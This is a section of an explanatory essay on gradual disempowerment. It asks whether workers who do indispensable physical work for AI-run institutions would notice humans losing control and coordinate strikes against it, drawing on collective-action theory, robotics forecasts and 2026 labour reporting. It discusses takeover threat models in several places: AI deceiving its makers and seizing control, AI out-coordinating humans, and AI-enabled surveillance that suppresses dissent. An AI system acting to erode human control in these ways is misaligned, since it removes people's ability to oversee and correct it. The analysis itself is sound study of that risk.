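# Whether Physical Workers Would Notice and Coordinate Against a Gradual Loss of Control to AI-Run Institutions

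## The claim that indispensable workers still need awareness and coordination

Gradual disempowerment is a possible future in which humans lose influence over economies, states and culture step by step, as AI systems replace them in work, decision-making and public life. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept as an alternative to the more familiar AI risk, in which a powerful system deceives its makers and then seizes control. The paper describes how humans could lose control without anyone plotting it. Firms hand decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to rivals that do. Governments do the same for fear of falling behind other governments, and people turn to AI for news, advice and company because it is cheap and patient. Each step can look reasonable to whoever takes it, but together the steps could permanently end human control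 over the systems that feed, govern and inform people.

This section examines the claim that workers' physical leverage over AI-run institutions counts for little unless they see that control is slipping away and can act on it together. An AI-run institution is one, such as a port, a power company or a hospital group, where AI systems make the main decisions, whoever formally owns or heads it. Physical leverage is the power that comes from doing bodily work that an institution needs and cannot yet hand to machines. The people who still drive, lift, wire, repair and clean in an AI-run institution could stop it by staying at home. This is a natural reason to think that people keep a hold over such institutions for as long as the institutions depend on their physical work.

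### Why people might not notice or coordinate

Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection in their summary, asking "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" They answer "Not necessarily", and their first reason is that power in the economy, the state or culture can be used to gain power in the others. People who lose influence in one of these usually look for help in another. For instance, they might vote for laws that protect jobs. But firms that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. As an example that didn't involve AI, they cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence lawmakers and public attitudes.

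Remedies can also backfire. If a state taxes AI profits and supports everyone out of the proceeds, people have an income, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the state must now make up for the economy's failure to serve people while it has less reason to look after them.

The body of the paper gives further reasons. During what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and the prosperity can mask the shift. AI could let a state predict unrest and suppress it before it builds pressure, and could give the state unusual influence over what its citizens believe, which would make coordination harder. Strikes and unions would lose force because employers could use AI instead of human labour.

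These reasons do not all apply equally to physical workers. The point about unions holds only if a machine can do the striker's job, and for a line repairer or a hospital porter there may be no such machine for years. The other reasons apply even without robots. Cognitive AI is enough to watch a workforce, lobby a parliament or write the news, and growth can hide a loss of influence whoever does the physical work. So there could be a period when the reasons to doubt workers' awareness and coordination apply in full but the reason to doubt their leverage does not. Kulveit and colleagues argue all of this from incentives and from parallels such as oil states that need little from their citizens, and did not measure whether people notice.

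### How long the hands stay human

The length of that period depends on robotics. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketched a sequence in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note it labels as rough. The first stage is AI-directed human labour, in which AI systems tell people what physical work to do and how to do it. Fully autonomous robot factories come later.

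Forethought expects AI to automate cognitive tasks first because key ones, such as AI research, are less varied than physical tasks, offices already produce many records that AI can learn from, and software avoids the practical difficulties of working in the physical world. Even once robots worked, they would spread more slowly than software, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, while millions of humanoid robots would take years to build.

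In this first stage a worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system follow the job and give specific advice in real time. The same recordings would allow AI to redesign the process across a whole plant, or to keep scattered crews in step on one large project. Forethought guesses that physical output could rise about tenfold: roughly double from bringing ordinary workers near the level of the best, triple from better-run firms, and double again from more people doing manual work. (The product is twelve, which they round down, and they call themselves uncertain about every factor.)

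The last factor deserves more attention than it gets in the note. If large numbers of people leave cognitive jobs for manual ones, as it assumes, manual workers as a group would be as necessary as ever. But each worker would be easier to replace, because many others would be looking for the same job and the AI would supply know-how that once took years to acquire. A walkout by the whole workforce would still stop the plant, but a walkout by ten people might not.

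As of late 2026, robots do not look ready to end this stage soon. The American company Figure reported in September that its humanoids completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Factory robots are more reliable but slow. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese bearing maker whose humanoids succeed more than 98% of the time but take 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that a skilled worker finishes in about 15. According to the same report, humanoids are at least eight years away from wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car plants. UBTech, a Shenzhen manufacturer, admitted in January that its Walker S2 reaches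 30 to 50% of human productivity, and Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026) adds that this holds only for certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* notes that a person still has to change the robot's hands between jobs, and most Chinese deployments are state-funded pilots and tests. Even so, City News Service reports that Chinese shipments are expected to reach 62,500 humanoids in 2026, up from about 18,000 in 2025, and UBTech aims to reach 80% of human productivity in 2027. An analyst cited by Infostart thinks 80% could be enough, because robots need no breaks or holidays. Most of the performance figures come from firms that sell robots.

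Physical leverage is therefore temporary, though how long it will last is unknown. Forethought expects the set of tasks at which people have a strong advantage to shrink and eventually disappear. It tentatively estimates that, once robots can make robots, their number might at first double about every year. The most recent doubling took six years.

### Work and coordination in Borretti's formula

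What would the people who do the bodily work have in the meantime? Fernando Borretti proposes a compact theory in his essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*. He calls a group empowered if it has a say in the political order of the state it lives in. In much of history, he observes, such a say belonged to people who had weapons and could act in concert, so his first attempt makes power equivalent to violence plus coordination. Modern voters do not fit, because they threaten nobody with arms. What they have in its place, he suggests, is that they do all the work, and without it the army runs out of food and the police go unpaid. The revised formula is:

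Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

On this theory, a group has power if and only if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold work that others depend on.

Borretti tests the idea on three populations. Medieval peasants had enormous leverage because they grew all the food, but they could not use it because they were illiterate, poor and dispersed. Industrial workers also had leverage, and they could use it because they had literacy, some wealth and cities in which to meet. People after AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do practically any job a human can) would have neither leverage nor the ability to coordinate. Many might still have jobs in care, teaching, hospitality or the arts, where customers want a human, but Borretti argues that these jobs carry no leverage because nothing would stop if every podcaster and personal chef went on strike. He first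 describes these people as the reverse of the peasants, educated and in constant contact but materially powerless. He then argues that they could not coordinate either, because cheap machine intelligence would let a state assign a highly capable analyst to watch each person.

His list does not include people who do indispensable physical work under instructions from AI. Their leverage would resemble that of both the peasants and the factory workers, so under the formula the outcome would depend on how well they coordinated. Unlike the peasants, they would be literate and have phones, but they might also be scattered and watched far more closely than factory workers were.

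Borretti's example is the Soviet Union, whose people were literate, had fairly modern communications and did all the work, yet gained few political rights. He rejects the simple explanation that the state would have killed them, because by that logic no country would ever have liberalised. He argues instead that surveillance and censorship of every channel destroyed their ability to coordinate. That is plausible, but he infers that they couldn't coordinate largely from the fact that they had little power. Unless somebody measures coordination separately from its results, the formula can fit almost any case of a needed population that has no say.

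Borretti raises a different objection himself. If power rests on material work, politics should have grown more authoritarian as employment moved into services, but the opposite happened. He replies that the material part of an economy stays vital however few people work in it. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet strikes in the rest can still paralyse the country, so truck drivers and dockers protect office workers too. He admits that he does not much like this reply because it is hard to falsify. It is consistent with liberal democracies carrying on unchanged until machines do all the material work and only then turning authoritarian, so no observation before then could count against it. The formula is better read as a way to organise the problem than as an established law.

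Labour sociologists had already drawn a similar distinction. Erik Olin Wright distinguished between structural power, which workers get from their place in the economic system, and associational power, which they get from forming organisations such as unions and parties. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), Beverly Silver divided structural power into the power of workers whose labour is scarce and the power of workers who can disrupt a great deal with a small stoppage, such as crane operators in a busy port. Borretti's "work" corresponds to this second kind of structural power. His "coordination" is broader than associational power, because people in a crowd can coordinate for an afternoon without belonging to an organisation.

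The sociologists' version also corrects the formula, because Wright and Silver treat these as separate sources of power. A worker with a scarce skill can win a raise alone by threatening to leave. But Borretti set out to explain how workers get a say in the political order, and his "and" is more convincing there because nobody gets that say by resigning. If former office workers crowd into manual jobs, as Forethought's arithmetic assumes, manual skills will become less scarce, but workers will keep their position. They will then be left with the kind of structural power that a worker can rarely use alone.

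### The horses that never went on strike

Horses are the extreme case of a workforce that people needed but that could not coordinate. The comparison comes from a comment on *Linkpost*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that shared an essay by the economist Robin Hanson arguing against urgency over AI risk. The commenter argues that horses could have combined to crush humans at some point in prehistory, and could have gone on strike for better conditions even in the 1900s, but did neither because they "weren't smart enough". He says humans are as bad at coordination compared with AIs as horses are compared with humans. He is presumably the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, since he refers to Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a forecast in the form of a story, as his own work.

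A sceptic in the same thread objects that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo agrees that building AI systems gives people a huge advantage, but only if they make the systems share their aims or limit what the systems can do. He does not think it matters much that AI systems start out inside human society, serving people. To show why, he imagines an island whose people forbid themselves to learn European ideas but hire ever more Europeans to work for them. After three centuries, the islanders are outnumbered a hundred to one in an economy that the newcomers run. He thinks it absurd to expect the islanders to remain in charge merely because the change was gradual and began on their terms.

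The comparison between physical workers and horses fails for a more basic reason than the one the sceptic gave. Workers can conceive of a strike and find out what their colleagues intend, which horses cannot do, and they have struck many times. When they fail to, the obstacle is usually something that can change, such as missing information, fear of dismissal or doubt about their colleagues. Unlike horses, they also have votes, property and courts. The comparison does show that being indispensable is not enough to give a group influence, since armies and farms depended on horses for centuries and horses never had a say in anything.

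The islanders are a better comparison in one way, because they can talk and organise. But the newcomers in the story end up doing the menial work as well as the management, so the islanders have no labour left to withhold. Their position resembles that of people after capable robots arrive. The story's ending also depends on Kokotajlo's reading of colonial history, and a reader who draws other lessons from that history will expect a different ending.

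### The claim as a chain

For physical leverage to preserve human control over AI-run institutions, or to win it back, five things have to be true at once:

1. The institution needs the workers, and cannot replace them with machines or with other people for as long as a stoppage lasts.
2. The workers notice that humans are losing control, even if wages and services are improving.
3. They blame the right cause, and so direct their demands at whoever or whatever can meet them.
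4. Each of them expects enough others to act, since few people will risk a job for a stoppage that they think will fail.
5. They act while it still works, before robots take over the critical tasks or monitoring makes a stoppage impossible to organise.

Workers need fewer links to use their leverage for other ends. A strike over shift lengths needs only the first and fourth, and it can halt a warehouse even if nobody there has a view on who governs the company. Such a strike might supply a missing link if the strikers look for a manager with the authority to settle and find none. The second and fifth links are harder to satisfy together, because a loss of control is easiest to see when it has gone a long way, and by then machines may be able to do the workers' jobs.

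## What needed workers obtain without coordinating

Several conditions must hold for physical leverage to protect human control, and being needed is the only one that requires nothing of the workers. An employer who cannot run a plant without electricians has to pay them enough to come to work, even if they have never wondered who controls the company and never speak to one another. If being needed secured everything people might want from an institution, workers would not also have to notice a loss of control and coordinate against it.

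### Looking after people because they are useful

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence protects people even more than elections do. They use "alignment" for the degree to which a system, whether an AI model or a whole economy, gives people what they want. Alignment is explicit when it comes from deliberate acts such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike, and implicit when it comes from the system's reliance on human labour and thought. For example, people can get coffee without protesting for it because farmers, shippers and baristas supply it, mainly to earn a living, and customers can pay for it because they do useful work too.

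The same reasoning applies to states. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reason to educate children and keep people healthy, and sometimes to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues think the effect of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

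They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. But South Korea's rulers conceded direct presidential elections in June 1987 after weeks of mass protest. The state's need for educated workers helps explain why it invested in education, and perhaps why so many people were able to organise, but it does not show that they would have won direct elections without protesting.

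Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe what could happen when workers are no longer needed. In their account, powerful actors (states, corporations and other bodies with large resources) look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the actors' hold on power, through votes or by other means. The intelligence curse is the loss of the first reason. Once AI does the work more cheaply, spending on schools, salaries and welfare no longer brings a return, so powerful actors stop investing in people. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

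Drago and Laine expect manual workers to keep some value "for a while", just as an oil state needs someone to get the oil out of the ground. The comparison is not very reassuring, because such a state, they observe, invests only enough to extract the oil and move it to a port, and most citizens gain little from the few jobs involved. An employer who needs people for a narrow task has reason to look after those people, but only while they do it.

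One of their own examples suggests that rulers may provide for people they hardly need if those people might rise up together. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers' policies depend on which threats they fear, and Oman's sultan had taken power in the middle of an armed rebellion. The comparison covers only two countries, so it cannot settle the matter.

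### What scarcity buys

Workers with scarce skills can have bargaining power without holding a meeting or forming a union. They may not even have to threaten to leave, because employers who fear losing them sometimes improve conditions before anyone asks. Drago and Laine mention the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley firms offered programmers.

The power that needed workers gain without coordinating is over the terms of their jobs. An employer who outbids a rival for a crane operator gives up money or convenience to get the operator, but the operator gets no vote on what the port ships or whether an AI system should run it. A firm could pay its crews very well and still hand every important decision to AI, and the high pay might even be the cheapest way to keep the crews from objecting.

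Pay can also fall while workers are still needed. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph in which wages rise for a time and then collapse before machines can do every task. They adapted it from simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In the simulations, machines take on steadily more complex tasks and people compete for those that remain, which pulls wages down. Meanwhile, firms accumulate equipment that makes the remaining human work more productive, which pushes wages up. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

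If the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over 20 years, wages grow slightly at first, then collapse until labour earns no more than capital. If the share falls to zero over five years, wages collapse after about three. A worker who judged her position by her pay would see nothing wrong in the early years.

Another simulation is more relevant to physical work. In it, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but there is a long tail of tasks they cannot do. Wages collapse early because so many displaced people are looking for work and there is too little capital to employ them productively, then recover as capital builds up. Some human tasks remain necessary throughout, so in the model people can be indispensable and badly paid at the same time. The model fits physical work only loosely, because it ranks tasks by complexity and a displaced accountant cannot become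 a licensed electrician overnight. But it shows why wages are a poor measure of whether an institution could manage without its workers.

### Quitting and dragging one's feet

People also resist on their own. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), the political scientist James C. Scott described a rice-growing village in Malaysia where poor villagers seldom confronted richer farmers openly. Instead, they worked slowly, pilfered grain, pretended not to understand and spread gossip. Such acts need little or no coordination and are hard to punish because nobody admits to them. They can also add up, and Scott gives the example of poor whites in the American Civil War, whose desertion and draft-dodging helped bring down the Confederate army.

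The village also had a dispute over automation. Combine harvesters had taken away much of the paid harvest work, but farmers still needed women to transplant the rice seedlings by hand. Some of the women hinted that they would not plant for farmers who hired the machines. The women were needed for one task and tried to use that to stop the automation of another, as physical workers might against an AI-run institution. They gave way when the farmers threatened to replace them with labourers from outside, and the combines stayed.

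Another weakness of hidden resistance is that it doesn't show what the workers want. If deliveries run late, whoever manages the depot cannot tell whether the drivers object to their shifts, their pay or the AI system that replaced their boss. Quitting is clearer, but it removes the person who objected. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organisation's decline may be the first to leave, which deprives it of its most active critics.

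A worker can refuse a particular order without organising anyone. Kulveit and colleagues note that police officers and soldiers can decline to carry out orders individually as well as in whole units. A technician who refuses to cut off a town's water has some control over what the institution does, if only for that moment. But she has to recognise that the order is wrong, and her refusal works only if the next technician also refuses. Individual refusal therefore protects people best against orders that almost everyone would find abhorrent, and a gradual loss of control may involve few of those.

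### When a handful of people can stop a system

Small groups escape some of the difficulties that large ones face. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that a stoppage would bring a group gains worth V in total, and would cost C to whoever brought it about. A member who would receive a fraction F of the gains has reason to pay the whole cost alone if

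F × V > C

even if everyone else is free-riding, that is, sharing in the gains without bearing any of the cost. Take gains of $1 million and a cost of $50,000. In a group of ten who share equally, each member stands to gain $100,000, so any of them has reason to act. In a group of ten thousand, each stands to gain $100 and nobody does. (The example assumes that one person can bring about the stoppage, which is true of very few jobs.)

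Something close to this happened in the United States on 25 January 2019, when about ten air traffic controllers stayed at home. A budget dispute had closed much of the federal government for 35 days, and controllers were working without pay. Flights into LaGuardia airport in New York stopped for a while, and later that day President Trump agreed to reopen the government. The controllers' union said it had not organised the absences. They probably achieved more than most strikes of ten people do, but it is hard to know how much they contributed, because pressure to end the shutdown had been building for weeks.

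The controllers wanted their wages. A group in the same position that wanted to limit what AI systems decide would face more resistance, and a small group is cheap to buy off. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers with oil money can keep the military and social elites loyal by sharing it with them. An AI-run power company could buy the loyalty of a few dozen control-room operators at little cost. It would also know which workers it could not run without, and could train substitutes for them or automate their jobs first.

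Even if a small group succeeded, it would win a say only for itself. If thirty technicians can veto whatever a power company does, some humans have control over it, but its customers and other workers may have no more control than before.

### Electricians and the data-centre boom

Scarce physical workers can use their strong position to get more work and good pay, as electricians have done by building data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. In The Iola Register's opinion piece *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too*, a leader of Local 26, the Washington-area branch of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), reported that its members worked about 14 million hours a year a decade ago and 28 million in 2025. Experienced members earn $62 an hour plus $30 in benefits. Hsu (2026), in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, interviewed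 a fourth-year apprentice who earned $43 an hour, had just moved up to 60 hours a week and was saving for a home.

The job site Indeed found that installation and maintenance jobs at data centres pay 42% more per hour than similar jobs elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians* (2026). Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports that Skillit, a hiring platform, puts the premium for data-centre construction at about 32%, and that 58% of construction firms in a survey said data centres were increasing competition for workers. Some of the premium may compensate for remote sites, but skilled workers are also scarce. OpenAI expects to need about 20% more skilled tradespeople than now exist, according to GBCA's *OpenAI partners with building trades to support AI infrastructure growth*.

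These workers are not only scarce but also have unions, so they could make joint demands. In March 2026 North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with over 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI covering training, labour standards, site safety, and support for policy and project approvals. In the announcement, NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, said that "none of this work happens without" America's skilled construction workers (NABTU, 2026). NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) describes an agreement, made a month later, to build OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campus in Michigan, with more than 2,500 jobs. Neither announcement gives the unions a say in how OpenAI trains or uses its models.

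The Michigan project comes under the National Maintenance Agreement, a standard contract for the building trades. The Boilermakers union lists a no-strike clause with "substantial penalties" among the agreement's features. If the Michigan contract follows the standard terms, the unions have given up the right to stop work in exchange for jobs and good conditions.

They have also become some of the industry's most active supporters. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) reports that unions worked against a proposed moratorium in Maine, new standards in Illinois and the end of a tax exemption in Virginia. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in September the IBEW, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union and others joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Blackstone in a campaign to head off construction bans in seven states. A bill proposed by Senator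 Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would use construction as leverage over AI by pausing new data centres nationally until AI safeguards are in place, but the unions whose members build the centres are campaigning against similar restrictions in the states.

Pay may explain this, since unions whose members do not build data centres often take the other side. AAUP, the American university professors' association, endorsed the Sanders bill alongside the National Nurses Union. The Huron Valley Area Labor Federation, whose territory includes the county where the Stargate campus is being built, called for a moratorium. Its president said in WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026) that most members get no benefit from construction but "sure as hell pay the cost".

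That pattern fits the idea that the work wins support, but high pay may not be necessary. Building-trades unions also backed the Keystone XL oil pipeline in the years after the 2008 crash, when many of their members were out of work, so jobs may be enough and scarcity pay may only strengthen an existing loyalty. The evidence comes mostly from union officials, and members may be less enthusiastic. The electricians also have not knowingly chosen pay over human control of AI. Hsu notes that most of the data centres Local 26 has built are for uses such as cloud storage, banking and streaming, and its political coordinator answers neighbours who worry about water and energy.

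Some leaders also doubt that they could stop the build-out. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told AP that if his union refused to build data centres they "would still be getting built". According to the union's own survey, its members work on over 90% of American projects, but a contractors' association suggests that only about a third of the workforce is probably unionised, as in the rest of commercial construction. McGarvey's statement is about the whole skilled workforce and McManus's is about one union, so they could both be right. If McManus is right, members who refused the work would lose their wages and change little.

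So far, it is mostly governors responding to voters who have slowed construction. Thibault's *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped new permits for the largest data centres in July, the first such halt by a state. Texas halted approvals in August. Public opposition may help construction unions bargain. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that it puts them in a good position to demand safety measures, job protection and a share of profits from AI companies.

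This opportunity may not last. Data centres need far fewer people to run than to build, and electricians already wonder whether too many of them will be looking for work when the boom ends, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*. Meanwhile, Google, Meta and BlackRock are helping to increase the supply of workers. One of Meta's courses lasts four weeks, while a traditional union apprenticeship takes four years.

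## Why withholding labour together is difficult

A few air traffic controllers or control-room operators can sometimes halt a system on their own, but they gain influence over decisions only for themselves. For a whole workforce to limit what AI systems decide, many people have to stop work at the same time, and most of them have something to lose. Economists and sociologists have several explanations for why people often fail to act together even when they would all gain from it, and each implies a different remedy.

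### Leaving the risk to somebody else

By Olson's rule, hardly anyone in a large group gains enough from a joint action to justify undertaking it alone, so everyone has a reason to free-ride. A strike for human control is more exposed to this problem than a strike for wages, even with the same workers and the same leverage, because more people share the gain. Suppose that the 2,000 staff of a power company went on strike to put people back in charge of deciding whose supply it cuts off. If they won, a million customers would benefit too, so each striker would receive about a millionth of the gain, compared with about a two-thousandth in a strike over pay. Her risk of dismissal would be the same in both.

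Olson argued that large groups act when members get something extra for taking part or face a penalty for staying out. Unions offer strike pay and legal help, and pickets make it unpleasant to go to work. He cited American unions in which over 90% of workers stayed away from meetings, yet over 90% voted for rules that obliged everyone to join and pay dues. The two can be consistent, because someone who would not pay for a benefit she gets anyway may gladly vote for a rule that makes everybody pay.

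Olson's theory probably underestimates how much people cooperate without such rules. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr tested this in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), a laboratory game in which players could put money into a common pot or keep it. About half of them gave more when others gave more, and a little under a third gave nothing whatever the others did. If workers behave similarly, many would join a strike if others did but would not strike alone.

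### A strike that hangs on one person

A person's participation threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on these thresholds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), applying it mainly to riots but listing strikes among its uses. Striking with only a few others is risky, especially for people who are easy to fire, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

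In a hypothetical warehouse with 100 workers, each worker will walk out once a certain number of others have. This threshold is 0 for one worker, 1 for another, 2 for a third, and so on up to 99. The worker with a threshold of 0 leaves first, which is enough for the worker with a threshold of 1. Two people are now outside, so the third follows, and in the end all 100 are on strike.

If the second worker's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first worker still walks out, but everyone else is waiting for at least two strikers and sees only one. The strike ends with a single striker, although the average threshold in the warehouse has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

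The general rule is a short equation. Let r be the share of the workforce already on strike, and let T(r) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. Then

r (next) = T(r (now))

and the strike stops growing when T(r) = r. Everything depends on whether the chain of thresholds has a gap, and averages do not reveal gaps. Granovetter notes that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching "a demented troublemaker", though the two crowds are almost identical.

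In one of his less contrived cases, the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve around an average of 25. About six people act if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone acts if it is just above. People don't have to become angrier on average for this jump to happen, because a wider spread means more people are willing to act early.

Whether a group acts together also depends on chance. Granovetter considers a city whose inhabitants have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and supposes that crowds of 100 form at random. In about half of them, either nobody starts or one person starts and nobody follows. Similarly, if a company had a hundred workers at each of many depots, some depots might walk out while others didn't, and managers might look for differences in local grievances that didn't exist.

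Friendships can make a worker more or less likely to join a strike. Suppose she will strike once half of the workforce has, and 48 of 100 are out. If she counts friends double, and 15 of her 20 friends are on strike, it is as if 63 of 120 workers were out, or 52.5%, so she joins. But friends who are still at work also count double, which can keep her from joining. In simulations of the evenly spread crowd, adding friendships usually kept people from joining one after another, and the most common result was a single participant. In the crowd with the gap, friendships rarely raised the total above five or ten.

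One person can decide the outcome in the warehouse only because each threshold belongs to a single worker. In a real workforce, many people share roughly the same threshold, and they talk to one another. An organiser who found that only one worker had gone on strike would look for the next most willing worker and try to persuade her, or strike alongside her. The model treats thresholds as fixed during the action, which is reasonable for a crowd that gathers for an hour in a public square but less so for a dispute that lasts for months.

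The threshold model is also hard to test, because a person's threshold can be observed only when they act. Granovetter describes an early attempt that used records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. The researcher estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. The model did worse than ordinary methods when the data explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more. Granovetter advised caution even about the good predictions, because some of the data could not have been collected before the events being predicted. Adopting contraception is also very different from joining a strike, which an employer may try to stop from spreading.

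The model suggests that, during a gradual loss of control, a quiet workforce is poor evidence that workers are content, and equally poor evidence that they are about to strike.

### How much easier greater leverage makes it

Thresholds describe what people do without showing why. A second example starts from their gains and losses.

A strike succeeds if 60% of the workforce joins it. A worker who joins gains 6 if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, perhaps because the employer dismisses her. One who stays at work gains and loses nothing. Let p be the chance of success as she sees it, and assume that the workforce is large enough for her own choice to make almost no difference to it. Joining is worthwhile if

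6p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 0

which means that p must be at least 40%.

Usually those who keep working share in the gains. If success is worth 5 to them, joining has to beat that:

6p − 4(1 − p) ≥ 5p

Now p must be at least 80%. Free-riding has doubled the confidence each worker needs to join, though the strike is no riskier and she wants it to succeed just as much. If staying at work were worth 6, she would have to be certain of success before joining, and if it were worth 7, she would not strike even then.

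If the worker has no idea what her colleagues will do and regards every turnout from nobody to everybody as equally likely, she will put the chance that at least 60% join at 40%. That is just enough in the first case but half of the 80% she needs in the second.

If the workers had more leverage, so that the institution had to give in when only 20% of them stopped, the same uninformed worker would put the chance of success at 80%. That is just enough for her to join even if those who stay at work gain 5, so the extra leverage offsets the free-riding. But if robots took over enough tasks that a strike needed 90% of the remaining workers, her estimate would fall to 10%, and she would stay at work in both cases.

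But leverage makes a worker more willing to strike only if she expects enough others to join. When a strike needs 20% of workers to succeed, they will all stay at work if they expect a smaller turnout and all join if they expect a large one, so either expectation proves correct. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the main result of the economist Thomas Schelling's work on the subject was that the same preferences can lead to more than one stable outcome. Workers who could win easily may go on working for years because none of them expects the others to strike.

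Workers may hesitate to strike unless they expect others to join, and unions usually address this with a ballot. If a union promises to call a strike only when 60% have voted for it, workers risk little by voting yes when support is thin, and a strong result gives them reason to expect that others will strike. Contracts that expire on the same day can similarly help workers with different employers strike together. However, people can vote for a strike and then go to work, so a ballot is only useful to the extent that they follow through.

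### Discontent that nobody can see

Both examples assume that workers can observe or estimate what others will do. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argues that the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part, because people had publicly supported governments they privately disliked. They hid their views, which Kuran calls preference falsification, because they could lose their jobs or worse for open dissent. A few months after the fall of the Berlin Wall, pollsters asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected one but not so soon, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

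When discontent is hidden, thresholds can fall throughout a population while behaviour stays the same, because the people with low thresholds still see nobody acting. A small event can then persuade one or two people to speak up, and others follow in turn. Granovetter had noticed a related problem, in which people have already changed their behaviour but conceal it, so many thresholds may have been passed without anyone knowing.

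An observer cannot use Kuran's argument to tell in advance whether a calm workforce is hiding discontent. Workers who say in a staff survey that they are happy with the AI system running their depot may or may not be telling the truth. After the event, it is easy to attribute any uprising to hidden discontent and any calm to real contentment, which should make one wary of both explanations.

Even if workers stopped pretending in private, that might not be enough for them to act together. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that joint action requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He argued that ceremonies, rallies and even Super Bowl advertisements partly serve to create it, since each member of the audience can see that the others are watching.

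His models include cases like that of four technicians, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. All are willing to walk out, but each will do so only if sure that at least three of the four will. They talk only in pairs. Ana and Carla each talk to Ben and Dev, but Ana never talks to Carla and Ben never talks to Dev. Ana therefore knows that three people, including herself, are willing, which is enough for a walkout.

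Ana still stays at work because, as far as she knows, Carla might be unwilling. In that case Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ana, and would not risk walking out. Dev would be in the same position, so Ana cannot count on either of them. The others reason in the same way, so all four stay at work even though each knows that enough people are willing. If any three of them had met and told each other they were willing, those three would have walked out.

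Granovetter's workers do not face this difficulty, because they decide one after another and can count the people already outside. Real walkouts are somewhere in between. A crew that has to decide before a shift starts is in Chwe's situation, while a crew across town that hears about the walkout an hour later is in Granovetter's. This is one reason a mass meeting can achieve what a hundred private conversations do not. Group chats have helped strikes spread quickly between workplaces, but a message creates common knowledge only if its readers can tell that the others have read it too.

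### Threats that are credible only now and then

Suppose workers do manage to coordinate once. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and later work, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modelled what a ruling group gives up when a majority could overthrow it, and why it sometimes gives up power instead of money.

In a simple version, a small elite receives a share θ of national income and the poor majority receives the rest. A revolt would destroy a share μ of the economy and leave the majority with whatever survived. The majority therefore gains by revolting if 1 − μ exceeds 1 − θ, which is to say if

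θ > μ

When the elite takes 40% of income, a revolt is worth it if it would destroy 30% of the economy but not if it would destroy 70%. Most of the time a revolt would destroy too much. In a slump or after a lost war it might destroy less, and for a while the threat of revolt is credible.

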